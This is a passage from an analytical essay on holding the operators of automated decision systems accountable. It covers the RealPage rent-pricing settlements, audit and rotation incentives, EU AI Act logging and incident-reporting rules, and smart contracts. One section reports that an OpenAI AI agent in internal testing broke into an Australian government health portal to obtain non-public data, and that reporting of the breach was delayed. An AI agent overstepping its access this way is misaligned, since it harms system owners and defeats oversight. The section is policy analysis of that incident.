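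RealPage employs "pricing advisors" who help landlords configure the software. Under the judgment, these advisors must swear, under penalty of perjury, that they have not passed on other owners' confidential data. The Justice Department may interview staff and inspect the software's code. A monitor, whom the department chooses and RealPage pays, will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, although the department can end it after four.

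These terms don't require a landlord to think about a rent before charging it. She could set auto-accept to approve every recommendation. That would be a serious gap if the aim were to ensure careful human review, but it matters less here, because a landlord who accepts a rent calculated from her own records and public listings without reviewing it is still not relying on her competitors' confidential data. The limits on data therefore protect tenants more than the right to override does.

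The judgment may still leave some alignment in place, because many landlords will keep using the same models. The Justice Department considered state-level training unlikely to harm competition in local markets, but tenants will find this prediction hard to check because the monitor reports to the department.

Enforcers have imposed related duties on the landlords. On 26 June 2026, MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reported that the court had entered a judgment against LivCor, one of the six property managers. LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million without admitting wrongdoing. Under the Colorado Attorney General's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal With Prejudice* (2026), it may not use outside software that requires it, or pays it, to accept recommended rents. It may use outside software with a price floor only if it chooses the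 floor by hand and without other owners' confidential data. It also may not agree with another landlord to use a particular product. It may use RealPage products that comply with RealPage's own judgment. These terms matter because RealPage's judgment does not bind other vendors. If a RealPage competitor offered discounts to landlords who accepted 95% of its recommendations, LivCor would have to refuse.

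The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a proposed settlement with Pinnacle, another of the six, that would place duties on individual operators. Pinnacle's revenue managers and senior property managers would have to swear that they have not used competitors' confidential data to set rents, agreed with another landlord on which product to use, or attended RealPage's user meetings. The company would also have to audit a randomly selected group of its property staff each year. Because a false statement could be a crime, a rent manager who might ignore a corporate policy has more reason to be careful.

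Like leniency, some of the settlements also encourage betrayal. Once RealPage settles with certain states, it must make at least 25 employees available for interviews to help the federal government pursue the remaining landlords. RealPage had not resolved all the states' claims by October 2026, when the court refused to dismiss them, according to *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims* (Perlman, 2026). Renters have also sued, and Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a Tennessee court has approved settlements of nearly $360 million.

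### Does it matter that the operator could refuse?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who independently decide to charge the same price have not made such an agreement. Companies that use pricing software therefore stress that a person can reject any of its recommendations.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea, 2025), guests sued several Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. According to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025), they first argued that the hotels had conspired to charge the recommended prices. They also argued, in the alternative, that the hotels' separate contracts with the vendor restrained trade even without a conspiracy. The trial judge rejected both claims, partly because the hotels were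 free to reject the recommendations and often did.

The guests dropped the conspiracy claim on appeal. In August 2025 the appeal court rejected the other claim, holding that competitors do not break the law merely by independently buying licences for software that recommends prices. The contracts left each hotel free to set its own rates.

The guests' case had other weaknesses besides this freedom. By then the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, and the trial judge had found no plausible allegation that the software used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025) disputes the decision and describes the software as using the hotels' confidential pricing information. Either way, a landlord who knowingly shares private leasing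 data with competitors would be taking a risk by relying on *Gibson*.

In *Platkin v. RealPage* (Arleo, 2026), New Jersey sued RealPage and a group of landlords, who asked the court to dismiss the case. *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the competition claims survived against most of them because the state alleged that all but one had largely ceded their pricing decisions to RealPage. At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so the state still has to prove them. But the decision suggests that the power to refuse RealPage's prices gives landlords little protection if they don't use it.

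Proving that a landlord ceded its decisions is hard. The Open Markets Institute's *RealPage Claims Berkeley Ban on Algorithmic Rent-Setting Violated Its Free Speech* reports that Arizona claims in its own lawsuit that landlords follow RealPage's recommendations more than 90% of the time and risk losing access to the software if they deviate too often. Like an operator's override rate, the 90% figure proves little by itself. The alleged threat of losing access would be much stronger evidence. A court could also ask whether a building's manager needed permission to refuse a recommendation, and what happened to managers who refused often.

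### The defendants' case

RealPage describes its software's rent recommendations as advice. A landlord may lawfully hire a consultant to study local rents and suggest a price, and RealPage argues that software should be treated the same way. It says that landlords still assess the advice against the needs of their own buildings, and that banning the advice would violate the right to free speech.

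There is evidence that pricing software can help landlords respond to the market. *Coordinated vs Efficient Prices* (2023), by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, compared American apartment buildings between 2005 and 2019. Buildings with the software raised rents more in good times and cut them more in bad times than buildings without it. This supports the companies' claim that the software does more than push rents up. But the paper also found signs that as more landlords in a local market adopted the software, rents rose across that market, even in buildings that did not use it.

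The companies' argument is strongest when the software uses public information, because a landlord could collect advertised rents herself and the software only saves her time. She could not lawfully walk into a competitor's office and copy its unsigned renewal offers, and calling the program's output "advice" doesn't explain why the program should be allowed to use those offers for her.

### New state laws

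California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to pricing methods that two or more parties use and that rely on competitors' data. It prohibits using or distributing such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing anyone to adopt a price the method recommends. A vendor that merely recommends a rent leaves the landlord free to refuse and does not break the coercion rule, but one that threatens to cut off landlords who refuse might. The law also makes it easier to start a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts tending to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently.

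New York went further with a law that took effect in December 2025. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". A landlord who acted on such a recommendation cannot defend herself by pointing out that she could have rejected it.

RealPage challenged the law, and on 29 September 2026 a federal judge temporarily stopped the state's attorney general from enforcing the rule against landlords. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) reports that the judge treated the recommendations as commercial speech, which the US constitution protects to some extent, and called the decision a "close call". Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that she objected mainly because the rule covered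 software whether it used public or confidential data.

The order leaves in place a separate ban on operating or licensing such software to help landlords avoid competing, and it does not stop private claimants from relying on the blocked rule. New York has asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage was still opposing that request in late October (Monterose, 2026, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).

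New Jersey's new law is tied more closely to confidential data. From July 2027, a landlord will break the law simply by subscribing to a service it covers, even if she rejects every recommendation. This is strict, but it makes sense if the main danger is that landlords pool their data, because a landlord who ignores the advice may still supply figures that raise rents elsewhere.

These laws are less useful when competitors use separate programs that learn to avoid competing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts. A real market has more competitors and changes faster, so the results may not carry over. If they do, an operator could notice what her program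 was doing and leave it running without making an agreement with anyone.

### Separation, rotation and audit

An employer can discourage staff from colluding with the people they oversee by assigning two reviewers instead of one. Suppose the investment firm gives the test results to two reviewers and rewards whichever reports a copied model first. The researcher now has to bribe both, so she can offer each at most $500,000, which is worth $300,000 to the reviewer. A reward slightly above $300,000 is therefore enough, half of what the firm needed with one reviewer. But the firm must pay a second salary and wait for two people to read the results. If the reviewers trust each other enough to negotiate with the researcher together, the necessary reward goes back up to $600,000.

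Rotating staff weakens the trust that a secret deal depends on. Suppose a researcher owes his reviewer $10,000 each month for overlooking his changes, and gains $5,000 a month from the deal after paying. If he refuses to pay, he saves $10,000 now but loses the future benefit. If there is a 95% chance each month that they will still work together the next, he can expect another 19 months, worth $95,000, so he pays. If the chance is only 50%, he can expect one more month, worth $5,000. He would rather keep the $10,000, and a reviewer who realises this will not agree to the deal.

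Klaus Abbink tested whether rotating staff reduces bribery in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004). In his laboratory experiment, some participants dealt with the same partner throughout and others kept changing partners. Changing partners reduced bribes by almost half. People who meet in a laboratory have no shared history, so rotation may work less well in an office where everybody knows each other.

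The main drawback of rotation is lost experience. If a reviewer needs three months to learn a system and moves every year, she spends a quarter of her time learning. EU law compromises on this for auditors. A listed company must generally change its audit firm after ten years, and the partners in charge of the audit must change after seven. A deployer could likewise keep reviewers in the same department but change whose work they check.

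Audits deter collusion by making discovery more likely. In the earlier example, the reviewer and the researcher each faced a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, and the firm needed a reward of $440,000. If random audits raised that chance to 30%, the most he would offer is $700,000, which would be worth $420,000 to her, and her expected fine would be $300,000. The reward could then fall to the difference, $120,000. Since the firm pays the reward for 5% of models, this would save an average of $16,000 per model, and the firm would come out ahead if the audits cost less than that.

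Real audits may only change the form of the abuse. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) describes an experiment with more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. When the chance of a government audit rose from 4% to certainty, the share of spending that went missing fell by eight percentage points, but officials gave more of the jobs to their relatives. Auditors can be bribed too, so their pay or promotion should not depend on anyone whose work they examine.

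Some of these methods also help against collusion with vendors. The person who chooses the fraud software should not be the only one who measures its mistakes, and the bank can invite competing bids every few years. However, switching vendors costs money and leaves staff with an unfamiliar system to oversee.

Moving staff around does little to stop collusion between competitors who share software, because their rent managers may never have met. The law has to separate the competitors' data instead. This also has a drawback, because a new apartment building has no rental history from which to calculate a rent. The RealPage judgment lets the company use another owner's data for such a building if the landlord has no comparable building, but the data must come from a different metropolitan area, so it may be a poorer guide to what local tenants will pay.

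## How can outsiders find out what the operator did?

A customer, tenant or regulator usually sees only the result of an operator's decision. To learn how the operator reached it, an outsider needs either a record made at the time and a legal right to see it, or an insider willing to talk. Separate reviewers, staff rotation and internal audits help an employer watch its own staff, but they are less useful to outsiders.

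### What a log has to show

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Once these duties start, in December 2027 for most listed uses, a regulator can demand the logs, but the Act gives a benefits claimant no right to read them.

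A log can satisfy Article 12 of the EU AI Act and still reveal little about the operator. The article requires logs to identify the person who verified a result only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. A benefits system's log might show only that the software proposed a suspension at 10:02 and that payments stopped at 10:03. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says a deployer needs more than an organisational chart to prove oversight. The deployer needs to document who the reviewer is, what authority she has, which events should make her intervene, how to escalate a problem, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

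For the bank's fraud reviewer, a useful log would answer these questions:

| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| What did the software propose? | The score, the recommendation, and the version and threshold in force that day |
| What could she have known? | The screen as she saw it and the files she opened |
| Did she make up her own mind? | The time of each step and any change of mind |
| Why did she accept or override? | Her reason, written before she knew the outcome |
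| Has anyone rewritten the record? | A separate list of later edits that she cannot alter |

A bank could ask an employee to explain every decision to override its software, along with two or three approvals chosen at random each day. Asking only about overrides would be less work, because approvals are so numerous, but it would leave most of her decisions unexplained. It would also give her a small extra reason to agree with the software, since she would have to type a paragraph each time she overrode it.

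AI agents need a longer record, which Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call "decision–action lineage". It runs from the source data through the recommendation, decision and action to the effect, with an entry for each handover between agents. This chain may cross several companies. If the bank's AI agent sends an address to a vendor's agent for checking, and that agent queries a third, each company only has to keep the logs it controls. Nannini and colleagues list transparency across such chains as an unsolved compliance problem.

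A deployer can most easily evade scrutiny by deleting its logs as soon as the EU AI Act's six-month minimum ends. A claimant who complains in the seventh month may find nothing left, and the deployer can point out that the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. But the Act also requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, so a deployer whose customers have years to sue would find it hard to defend keeping logs for only six months.

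### What the affected person may ask

People affected by a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. In February 2025, the CJEU explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the customer failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating business.

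The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand either. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally refused access when an explanation would reveal a trade secret. The court ruled that a country may not settle the conflict in advance with such a rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. SCHUFA's refusal to disclose its factors and weights would therefore now be subject to this review.

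A company can still give an explanation that is true but unhelpful. Imagine that fraud software proposes a freeze at 80 points and gives a customer 87, including twelve for payments to a new recipient and nine for a foreign login. Without either one, he would have scored below 80, so either would explain the freeze. If the login rule mostly catches migrants who visit their families, the bank can truthfully tell him about the payments and never mention the login. The bank also normally has a month to answer, and can take up to three if his request is complex.

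A customer largely loses the right to an explanation of the automated system's logic if a person really made the decision. He can still request his own data, but this may not tell him who looked at it. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), a man who was both a customer and an employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know which colleagues had opened his customer file. The CJEU held that he could learn when and why they had opened it. He could not have their names unless he needed them to exercise his rights, and even then the court would have to consider the colleagues' own rights.

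Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. Someone significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an official made it. The article does not give that person a right to see the official's log.

### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

Logs and explanations help people who already know that something has happened to them. An incident report is supposed to tell those who don't.

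In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency behind Robodebt, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

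OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia uses to collect security tips from the public. Staff opened the message the next afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the impact "low" and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and the public learned of it a few days later.

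OpenAI took 54 days to notice that its agent had hacked an Australian government health portal, and another 29 to report the breach. The government then took nine more days to tell the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

OpenAI blamed the second delay on "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough" and that it is better to inform people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's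 email. The government depended on the company to report itself, and nothing clearly required OpenAI to do so. Both OpenAI and Anthropic conceded that reporting was at their own discretion, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days from becoming aware of a serious incident, 10 days if someone may have died and two days for the most serious categories, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. If the provider does not reply to the deployer within 24 hours, the deployer must report the incident, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* also lists a five-day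 limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, but this seems to come from the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models rather than from Article 73. California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

If each of these rules had covered the Medicare breach, and the clock had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by the following dates:

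| Rule | Time allowed | Last day to report |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | 15 August |
| EU voluntary code | 5 days | 17 August |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days | 27 August |
| California | 15 days | 27 August |
| What OpenAI did | 29 days | 10 September |

All of them would have been quicker, but probably none would have applied, even to the same breach on a local government's website. The American laws mainly cover death, injury and catastrophic risk. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers grave harm to health, property, the environment or critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An AI agent reading aggregate statistics and file names does not clearly fit any of these categories. Article 73 was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but it applies only to high-risk systems,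 and providers can argue that it has no practical effect until the postponed rules for those systems begin.

Incident reporting also has narrower gaps. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, a police force that deploys a high-risk system need not hand over sensitive operational data when it reports an incident. Latham & Watkins describe a proposal to limit Article 73 reporting to violations of fundamental rights in sectors with equivalent reporting rules.

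Australia may adopt a wider reporting duty. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. Albanese said they included mandatory reporting, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. But the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only a recommendation to "consider" it. The proposed duty would cover "misaligned behaviour", which would include this case. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report "rapidly", and it is considering an offence of failing to prevent harm by a model, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It has not yet set a deadline.

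A deadline that runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident doesn't shorten the first delay, before the company notices, and may lengthen it. A company that carefully reviews its AI agents' runs exposes itself to penalties for what it finds, and it can keep the deadline from starting by never reviewing them. Legislators could start the deadline when the company should have known, or require regular reviews. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, Australia is expected to give some protection to companies that report on time, which would also reduce the incentive not to look.

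The recipient must also be able to act on the report. Between July 2019 and June 2025, Services Australia dealt with only 27% of its own confirmed data breaches within the required time, according to the national audit office's findings in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. A law that requires a report within 72 hours should name an office that will read it within a few hours of receiving it.

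### Insiders who report

An employee may know about misconduct long before a regulator does. The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects workers who report breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act. Employers with at least 50 workers must provide an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond within three months. If an employer dismisses or otherwise punishes someone who has reported a breach, it must prove that it acted for another reason. This helps the employee, who can rarely see why her managers made the decision.

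California's law on advanced AI models also protects whistleblowers, but mainly staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. A programmer on another team who discovers such a risk may have to rely on general employment law.

American securities law pays informants. If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC awards the informant between 10% and 30% of what it collects. An employee who earns $200,000 a year and fears five years without work stands to lose $1 million by reporting. If the likely sanction is $10 million, the highest award would be $3 million, and reporting would pay if the case had more than a one-in-three chance of success. The lowest award would be $1 million, so she would break even only if the case were certain to succeed.

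These fears are realistic. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Of the employees who reported under their own names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where informants can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, but 14% elsewhere. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

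Whistleblower rewards that are paid as a share of a financial penalty are useless when there is no penalty. Australian police opened no investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics, and OpenAI is unlikely to face any consequences. An OpenAI employee who had warned the Australian government in August would have earned nothing under a scheme like the SEC's.

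Employers can discourage reports by contract, as Two Sigma's exit agreements did. Legal protection against retaliation is also limited. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the SEC scheme's protection covers only people who have gone to the SEC. Someone fired for telling her manager first has to look for protection in another statute.

### Auditors and the people who pay them

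An outside auditor can examine an operator's work without waiting for a complaint. But an auditor chosen and paid by the audited company may lose next year's contract for reporting honestly.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment that changed this arrangement for a random selection of 473 plants. The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. The auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers made the three changes to the auditing together, the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

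A regulator could collect a fee from each deployer and assign the auditors itself. This remedy for pollution audits should also work here, although an operator's judgement is harder to measure than polluting gas. RealPage's settlement partly follows this arrangement, because the Justice Department chooses the monitor but the company pays it.

Deployers can also avoid an audit by emphasising the human's role in decisions. New York City has required annual bias audits of certain hiring software since 2023, but only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces an employer's discretion. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. Many of the others may not have used such software, but outsiders cannot tell, because each employer decides for itself whether its recruiters rely on a score heavily enough to need an audit.

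Public auditors do not depend on a client's fee, but they cannot make anyone fix the weaknesses they find. Australia's national audit office (ANAO) examined how Services Australia handles cyber incidents, and the agency agreed to ten recommendations. An AI agent later broke in, and the agency did not notice.

### When the evidence is missing

Courts have long dealt with people who withhold evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality.

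How readily a court should presume fault from a missing log depends on how often logs are lost by accident. Suppose that in 100 disputes the operator's log would prove fault in 30 and clear the operator in 70. The deployer hides every damaging log and also loses 10% of all logs by accident. The missing logs would be the 30 damaging ones and seven harmless ones, so a court that presumed fault would be right 81% of the time. If the deployer lost half of all logs by accident, 35 harmless ones would be missing, and the court would be right only 46% of the time. A duty to keep logs therefore makes a missing log stronger evidence of fault, because fewer logs are lost by accident.

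In American federal courts, if a party loses electronic records it should have kept, the judge may tell the jury to assume the records were unfavorable to that party only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. Otherwise, the judge may do no more than is necessary to repair the harm to the opponent's case.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, helps claimants more. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees a document. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which should prevent a manufacturer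 from overwhelming a patient's lawyer with raw data.

Article 10 tells the court what to presume:

- The product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
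- Either or both, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also argue that it does not have the evidence, because the disclosure duty covers only evidence it has at its disposal. A manufacturer that lawfully deleted its logs after seven months may therefore escape the first presumption.

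The larger gap concerns the operator, because the directive deals with manufacturers and other businesses that supply products. It covers injury, damage to property and lost data. A patient could use it against the maker of diagnostic software, but could not use it to obtain the record of how long a radiologist looked at the scan. A customer who lost only money when the bank froze his account could not use it at all. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims against users of AI systems easier. Bauer notes that the European Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025 and has planned no replacement, so claims against deployers and operators still depend on each country's ordinary rules of evidence.

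### The price of a better record

The log that would prove the bank's reviewer opened a file also shows when she took breaks. Software that uses such logs to score her performance may itself be high-risk under the AI Act, whose list includes systems for monitoring workers. The bank could limit the intrusion on her privacy by keeping detailed logs sealed until someone disputes a decision, and by letting auditors rather than her manager draw the random samples.

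People also write differently when they expect a lawyer to read it. If the reviewer knows that a missing reason will count against her, she may protect herself by pasting "transactions reviewed, risk confirmed" into all forty files, without explaining the decision to the customer. An auditor can compare her stated reasons with the files she opened, and should distrust a reason that appears word for word in hundreds of cases.

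Operators often keep information secret even when they have a duty to disclose it. While Services Australia was investigating the breach, its head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Such a delay can be reasonable, since announcing an unrepaired weakness invites others to exploit it. But the government has still not released the full review, and the public knows the timeline mainly because Senator Fatima Payman requested the correspondence. According to IDM, the agency had earlier granted one of 18 freedom-of-information requests for its privacy assessments and refused 14 on grounds of legal privilege.

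Finally, a complete record may be too large for people to read. The week before Kwon appeared at the Australian inquiry, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, according to Information Age. If the data were all plain text, one person reading at a normal speed would need roughly 280 million working years. OpenAI therefore uses its own AI models to search for misconduct by its AI agents, so outsiders have to trust both the models and the company.

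An outside auditor could instead check a random sample of runs. If she read 3,000 and found no break-in, she could be 95% confident that fewer than one run in a thousand contained one. A billion runs could still include almost a million break-ins. She can use sampling to test whether a company's search tool works, especially if she plants known incidents for it to find, but sampling is a poor way to discover a single night's intrusion into a health portal.

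## Can code replace duties that courts enforce?

Investigating an operator's conduct afterwards is slow and often fails, so some engineers would rather take away her power to misuse the system. Their main tool is the smart contract, a self-executing program on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep and check so that no single person can quietly alter it. Despite the name, a smart contract need not be a legal agreement. Hinkes describes it in *The Limits of Code Deference* as instructions to computers, although it may carry out part of an agreement made in words.

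### The case for code

The pension fund manager who delayed the fund's order so that she could trade for herself made £10,000, and a court could make her give it up only if somebody found out. If the trustees had instead put the money into a smart contract that nobody could pause and that bought the shares whenever the price fell to £20, she could not have delayed the order. The trustees would not have needed to catch her, prove what she did or collect a judgment.

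Unlike a fine, a program that blocks the transaction works even if the manager is unlikely to be caught, has no money, or lives abroad. Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who proposed smart contracts in the 1990s, wanted to build contract terms into hardware and software to "make breach of contract expensive" (quoted in Hinkes).

Smart contracts also let people bind themselves. Trustees can break a promise not to abandon their investment policy in a panic, but they cannot abandon a policy written into a program if nobody holds a key that can change it. Anyone who reads code can inspect the terms before paying in, and the same terms apply to the founder's relatives and to strangers. This is a real advantage for people whose only alternative is a slow or corrupt court.

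### Where discretion returns

Even without the manager's pause button, other people still have power over the fund's money. *In Code(rs) We Trust* (Walch, 2019) calls public blockchains "trust-shifting" because their users rely on programmers, whose names they may not know, instead of a company's directors.

Programs need repairs, so developers often keep an upgrade key, a password that lets its holder replace the code. In November 2021 a thief tricked a developer of bZx, a cryptocurrency lending service, into opening an infected document, obtained his keys and stole about $55 million. The theft affected two networks where those keys still controlled the service, but not a third, where the developers had already handed control to a vote of users. Giving up a key can therefore protect people. But locking the code is not enough if people can still change what it does by other means, as Two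 Sigma found when it left its models' parameters open to editing.

A smart contract also cannot observe share prices or the weather, so it needs an outside source, called an oracle, to supply this information. In October 2022 a trader bought large amounts of a cryptocurrency that the lending platform Mango Markets accepted as security for loans. The price reported by the platform's oracles rose more than tenfold. The program worked as written when he borrowed about $110 million against his inflated holdings and withdrew it.

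Where users vote on changes, whoever has the most votes has the discretion. In April 2022 someone borrowed about $1 billion for a few seconds, used the money to get a large majority of the votes in a project called Beanstalk, and approved a proposal that handed over the project's reserves. The proposal had been public for a day, but nobody stopped it.

Finally, people maintain the network that these programs run on. In March 2013 Bitcoin split into two conflicting ledgers because only some computers were running a new version of its software. Walch recounts how leading developers chose which ledger would survive and persuaded miners, the businesses whose computers add new transactions, to support it. Some miners lost significant sums as a result.

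### The DAO

The best-known test of whether people will abide by code came in 2016 on Ethereum, a blockchain designed for smart contracts. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members pool money and make decisions through smart contracts. The first famous one, The DAO, raised about $150 million and was meant to work like a venture capital fund run by its investors. Hinkes notes that it avoided incorporation and tried to disclaim any legal relationship with its participants. Its terms gave the code priority over any description of it in words. Even so, a group of "curators" decided which proposals could go to a vote.

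An investor who wanted to leave The DAO could ask for her share back. Its program sent the money first and reduced her balance afterwards. In June 2016 a thief wrote a program that responded to each payment by requesting another before The DAO had reduced the balance. Someone entitled to 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, could therefore collect 100 repeatedly. The thief drained roughly $50 million. Anyone could have inspected the code, and five days before the theft the company behind the code had assured investors that a newly discovered flaw of this type did not endanger their money.

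The DAO's rules held the stolen ether in a new account for about four weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to act. They could leave the money with the thief, who had only used the program as written, or change the ledger. They wrote software that would return the ether to investors and asked miners to adopt it. According to Walch, very few miners or ether owners voted in the polls beforehand, but the developers went ahead. Enough miners agreed in July for the change to succeed. A minority kept the old ledger running under the name Ethereum Classic.

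A small number of developers and miners had therefore decided a dispute over $50 million. Walch reports allegations that some developers supported the change because they had lost money themselves. A judge who had invested in The DAO would have had to step aside, but no rule required the developers even to disclose their holdings.

Their decision may well have been fair, and no court could have returned the money so quickly. But they did not have to treat the next victims the same way. In 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program made by the software company Parity, locking up more than 500,000 ether. Owners of ether voted against a proposal to restore it. A court that helped one group and refused the other would normally have to explain why it treated them differently.

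Nobody has been convicted of the theft from The DAO. In 2017 the SEC concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities, and so subject to American investor-protection law, but it chose not to bring a case. The developers explained themselves publicly by choice. They were not accountable in Bovens's sense, because no forum could make them do so.

### What the program leaves out

People can only write a rule about a problem they have anticipated. Unlike an official applying a policy, a smart contract cannot process a new argument, because it accepts only the inputs its programmers planned for. If the pension fund's program is set to buy a company's shares at £20 and the company announces a fraud that morning, the program will still buy them unless its programmers planned for such an announcement.

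Motive is even harder to write into code. A manager might pause an order because she suspects bad data or because she wants to trade ahead of the fund, and she presses the same button either way. Removing the button prevents both the legitimate pause and the abuse. Courts can examine messages and question witnesses to determine her motive, though this does not always lead to a conviction. A jury convicted the Mango Markets trader of fraud and market manipulation, but in 2025 the trial judge overturned the verdict, partly because prosecutors had not proved that he made a false statement to the platform. A platform that relies entirely on code may make few promises that a court can enforce.

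A blockchain identifies accounts rather than people. It can show that money moved from one address to another, but it cannot make an address's owner answer questions or hand over documents. It also cannot stop two people who each hold a key from privately agreeing to misuse them. If money has already left the system, the program can compensate victims only from what it still holds, so a $1 million reserve would cover 2% of a $50 million theft.

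Removing the operator can also leave the authorities with nobody to pursue. In 2024 an American appeals court held that the Treasury could not impose sanctions on unchangeable programs behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Nobody could own or control the programs, so they were not property under the sanctions law.

### Agreeing not to sue

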